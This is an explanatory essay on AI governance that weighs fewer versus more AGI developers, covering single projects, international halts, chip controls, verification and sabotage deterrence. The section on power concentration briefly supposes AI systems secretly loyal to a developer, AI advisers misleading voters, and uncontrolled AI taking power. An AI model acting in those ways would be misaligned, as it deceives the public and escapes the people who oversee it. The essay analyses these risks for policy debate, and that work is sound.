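When a few AI developers hold back while others keep working, much of the danger remains. Some researchers conclude that the world needs fewer developers of the most powerful AI, just one, or none for now. Each independent developer adds another chance of a fatal mistake or of a weapon reaching the wrong hands. But with fewer developers, each holds more power, and nobody else may be able to check it. The claimed tradeoff is that having fewer developers lowers the risk of extinction but raises the risk of permanent tyranny.

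The proposals are mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

### A single project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, considers whether Western countries should merge their AGI developers. A merger would end the competition that tempts Western companies to neglect safety. The gain may be modest, because laws could also reduce that temptation. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

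The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause later. But China might merge its own developers in response, and a project founded to beat China would be politically hard to stop at the crucial moment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the leaders of an American government project keep the option of giving up rapid development if they find they cannot do it safely.

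Hadshar and Davidson guess that merging AI projects into one would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure. Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident a single project would be good.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favors a project run jointly by several democracies. It would have a monopoly on AGI, so it could slow down without losing to a competitor, and its members would restrain one another. He suggests nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders,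 so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight.

MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centers, and each country would hold only part of the encrypted weights. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its profits. The members would refuse AI-related trade with countries that didn't stop.

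MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organization that Western countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites. China could join MacAskill's project but not as a founder, and the rules would preserve American dominance. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues, drawing on the failed Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons, warn that rivals will not regard such an arrangement as fair.

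A project that excludes a rival may also start the race it was meant to win. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers of racing: the other side may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing could be justified if the opponent were certain to race, but that a country's conduct affects what its opponent does.

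### An international halt

Others want nobody to build superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that could keep a halt in place for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The main rules are:

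- **Training.** The coalition bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and must approve and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴.
- **Chips.** Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Research.** Scientists may not look for methods that bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
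- **Enforcement.** Countries that refuse face export controls and sanctions, and if necessary the coalition disrupts their projects.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

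They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. But they think the present course is more dangerous, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and between one and ten people might control it. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that leaving companies alone keeps power dispersed, but it does not show that a halt is better than regulating the companies.

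### Rules, enforcement and development

A central body could write the rules, enforce them, or build the AI itself, and the debate often treats these three kinds of centralization as one.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them | Who builds the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under national laws | Each government | Each government | Several companies |
| Companies under a safety treaty | Governments together | Each government, with outside checks | Several companies |
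| International project | The project's members | The members, mainly through trade | One project |
| International halt | A council led by the United States and China | Mainly those two countries | Nobody |

Common safety rules therefore do not necessarily require a single developer. The Montreal Protocol has common rules but no single enforcer or manufacturer. A halt requires much stronger enforcement, most of it hegemonic, but the enforcers would have no superintelligence to use. A single project would have to be trusted with the technology as well as the rules.

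### How AI could make power permanent

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, explains why AI might remove the ordinary limits on rulers. Large projects now require many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems did the work, a small group would no longer have to persuade so many others that its aims were acceptable.

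Such a group might seize power by force. A president could order the military's AI systems to obey him rather than the law, or a developer could secretly make its models loyal to itself before the army started using them. Power could also shift gradually. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work and taxes, and the companies' AI advisers might mislead voters about what was happening.

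The new rulers could be very hard to overthrow. Strikes would have little effect if machines did all the work, and an AI system could carry out a dictator's wishes after he died. 80,000 Hours calls these possibilities speculative. AI progress may be too even for anyone to get far ahead. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* predicts that if progress is very fast, there will be a period when the first project to build AGI could decide what happens to everyone else. The project might share its power, but nobody could force it to.

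Some critics compare a single AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. People behave well partly because they depend on others, and a project that needed nobody's cooperation would lose that restraint. Everyone else would be at its mercy even if it treated them kindly. This danger exists only if the project can control its AI. If it can't, the AI has the power instead, which is the danger a single project is supposed to prevent.

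80,000 Hours concedes that concentration might reduce other risks. A sole developer would have no competitor to beat, and fewer people could get hold of a dangerous model. But rivals who expected the winner to rule permanently might take desperate risks to avoid losing. The organization cannot say whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks overall.

### Thiel's "Antichrist or Armageddon"

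Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, describes the tradeoff in religious terms. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he recalled the postwar slogan "one world or none", which presents world government as the only alternative to nuclear destruction. He thinks the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" describes the same choice but makes both options sound bad, which encourages people to look for a third.

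Thiel uses "Antichrist" for a person or system that seeks to rule the whole world. He expects it to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". People would have nowhere to flee from a world state, and it might have to monitor every keystroke to control AI. Thiel says people should worry about both dangers but "way more" about the Antichrist, because hardly anyone worries about it. He also thinks that stopping technology would make the economy stagnate and then make governments harsher.

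Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in 2025 Thiel called Bostrom, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He declined to offer a formula for resisting the Antichrist. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later essay in which the Antichrist is a well-meaning administrator who uses existential risk to justify his authority. Lichtenberg observes that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies, and that calling them servants of the Antichrist makes it impossible to discuss whether a particular rule is good.

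Thiel's financial interest does not prove him wrong, and frightened people do sometimes give rulers too much power. But the fact that fewer people worry about a danger does not make it larger. He also treats treaties and safety rules as steps toward a world state without showing that they usually lead to one. The Montreal Protocol, for example, has not led to one.

### A calculation with two risks

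Suppose that ten developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing extinction over some period. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%.

A single developer with the same 0.5% risk replaces them, but adds a chance t of permanent tyranny. It avoids both disasters with probability 0.995 × (1 − t), so it is the safer choice only if

0.995 × (1 − t) > 0.995¹⁰,

which means that t must be below about 4.4%.

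Now suppose the ten stay separate but follow shared rules that cut each one's risk to 0.1%. Their combined risk falls to 1.0%. A single developer that still had a 0.5% risk would then be safer only if t were below about 0.5%.

These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured any of the risks. The calculation also assumes that developers fail independently, that tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, that competition does not affect how careful anyone is, and that ten developers create no risk of tyranny. The next table leaves out the shared rules and changes these assumptions one at a time.

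| Change | Extinction or tyranny with ten developers | One developer is safer if t is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| All ten fail together or not at all | 0.5% | 0% |
| Tyranny is half as bad as extinction | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as extinction | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Racing doubles each of the ten developers' risk | 9.6% | 9.1% |
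| Competition over safety halves it | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| The ten also create a 3% risk of tyranny | 7.7% | 7.3% |

Developers who use similar training methods probably share some flaws, which weakens the case for reducing their number. Comparing tyranny with extinction requires a moral judgment. People under a permanent dictatorship might still live comfortably, as 80,000 Hours notes, but a cruel one could be worse than extinction.

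Preventing a race is the strongest reason to prefer one developer, but it applies only if consolidation ends the race. Suppose Western companies merge, Chinese companies do the same, and competition between the two projects raises the risk from each to 2.5%. The two projects together would then be as dangerous as the original ten developers.

The result for shared rules depends on everyone obeying them. If nine developers cut their risk to 0.1% but the tenth refuses and has a 5% risk, the total is 5.9%, higher than when all ten were at 0.5%. Somebody must therefore be able to restrain the tenth developer, and that enforcer may become a tyrant. If the enforcer can bring all ten down to 0.1%, having one is safer than having no rules as long as the risk of it becoming a tyrant is below about 3.9%.

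### One institution or several?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of international organizations to examine who should write such rules. They define centralization as putting the coordination, oversight or regulation of an issue under one global institution. They therefore discuss rules and enforcement, and say little about a single developer.

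A central institution can have more influence and keep policies consistent. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate institutions can work against each other, as when the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs, which warm the climate. Poor countries and campaign groups also struggle to send people to many different meetings.

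But creating a central institution takes a long time. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Nineteen countries agreed on a 26% tariff cut in eight months in 1947, while the 125 parties to a later round of trade talks took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

A central institution may be brittle, because if it fails to adapt or an industry captures it, there may be nothing else to rely on. Several separate bodies would all have to fail at once to leave the same gap. A central institution also gives lobbyists only one place to apply pressure. But when there are many forums, a powerful company can afford to send representatives to all of them, while its critics cannot.

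The last problem is that strict rules keep countries out, while rules that everyone accepts may achieve little. Negotiators gave the Paris Agreement on climate change few legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and advised watching whether existing institutions learned to work together.

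AI governance has stayed fragmented, and the objection about speed is stronger now because many generations of models would be released during an eleven-year wait like Kyoto's. But the argument about brittleness applies poorly to a weakest-link hazard, because having several regulators does not help if a careless developer can move to the country with the weakest one.

Later proposals start with a few powerful countries, aiming for deep commitments first and broad membership later. MacAskill starts with nine countries, and Scher and colleagues with two. Hatz reports the objection that such small groups may divide the world into countries that have the technology and countries that do not.

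### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make dangerous technology less harmful without giving anyone more power. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls this approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Developers would prioritize tools that protect people without depending on a central authority, such as secure software, air filters and vaccines that any modern hospital could make.

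He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Indoor air filters have already slowed the virus, and pocket devices detect it. About 60% of people put on masks when a device beeps and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months, without anyone having to watch every laboratory or order the public to stay indoors.

The strongest objection, as with Bostrom's "golden balls", is that attack may outpace defense. Scher and colleagues think biological weapons may be impractical to defend against, and attackers could have a head start even in computer security, where defense may eventually win. Buterin himself finds it a compelling criticism that superintelligence may arrive before the defenses are ready.

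He therefore proposes two ways to slow the danger down. The first is legal liability, extended to the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. The second, if liability is not enough, is to make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies all approve their continued use every week. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

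The pause button would centralize enforcement but not development. Any of the three bodies could stop the chips, but none could use them to build AGI, and they could not exempt a favorite company or army because one approval would cover every chip. A body could still use the threat of withholding approval to get something else it wanted. Buterin calls both measures temporary because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

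### Control of chips and large training runs

A permanent version would control only chips and large training runs, not other AI work. Under the "Chips for Peace" proposal that Hatz describes, participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and deny essential supplies to countries that stayed out. Most people would never deal with the regulators because they don't need thousands of advanced chips.

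However, narrow control may not stay narrow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about four years, few enough to need no approval under their plan. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their rated speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but about two weeks for 10²².

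Scher and colleagues would restrict research because they fear that home computers would otherwise become dangerous, and they find monitoring everyone's computer morally undesirable. But restricting research means watching scientists as well as data centers, and controlling chips was supposed to avoid that kind of power. Without restrictions on research, a limit on chips would probably only delay the problem by some years.

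### Verification between rivals

A self-enforcing agreement could avoid the need for a world authority if the United States and China could each check what the other was doing. Scher and colleagues assume that neither will trust the other or an international agency, so each would also use its own intelligence services. Large data centers are hard to hide. There are probably only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers with the necessary skills, so inspectors could interview many of them, and whistleblowers could report secret work.

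But each side would suspect that the other had hidden some of its existing chips. Inspectors thorough enough to rule this out might learn military or commercial secrets. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that countries need a lot of trust before they share information about complex technologies. The United States and China also have more to fear from each other than Argentina and Brazil did when they opened their nuclear plants.

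Verification also cannot keep a country in an agreement. A country that still has its data centers can leave and start a forbidden training run, as North Korea left the nuclear treaty before testing a bomb. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could give the other members a decade or more to respond, according to Scher and colleagues. They would rather keep the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and rely on close monitoring and a credible threat to intervene. Their plan still depends on enforcement by powerful states.

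### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rival states might restrain one another without a treaty. Hatz explains their idea of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which they adapted from nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to use superintelligence to dominate the rest, the others could sabotage its data centers. Since every country's data centers would be vulnerable, none should try. This would not require central rules, a central enforcer or a single developer.

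For the threat to work, a government must notice a rival's attempt in time, be able to stop it, and be willing to risk war. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt all three. AI is harder to count than missiles, and measurements of its abilities are unreliable. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Bombing data centers in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, and they find it hard to imagine either country doing so over work that still looked harmless.

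A government might take that risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. But the threat then becomes believable only late in the race, when leaders would have little time and incomplete information. It also would not prevent a fatal accident in a project that seemed too ordinary to attack.
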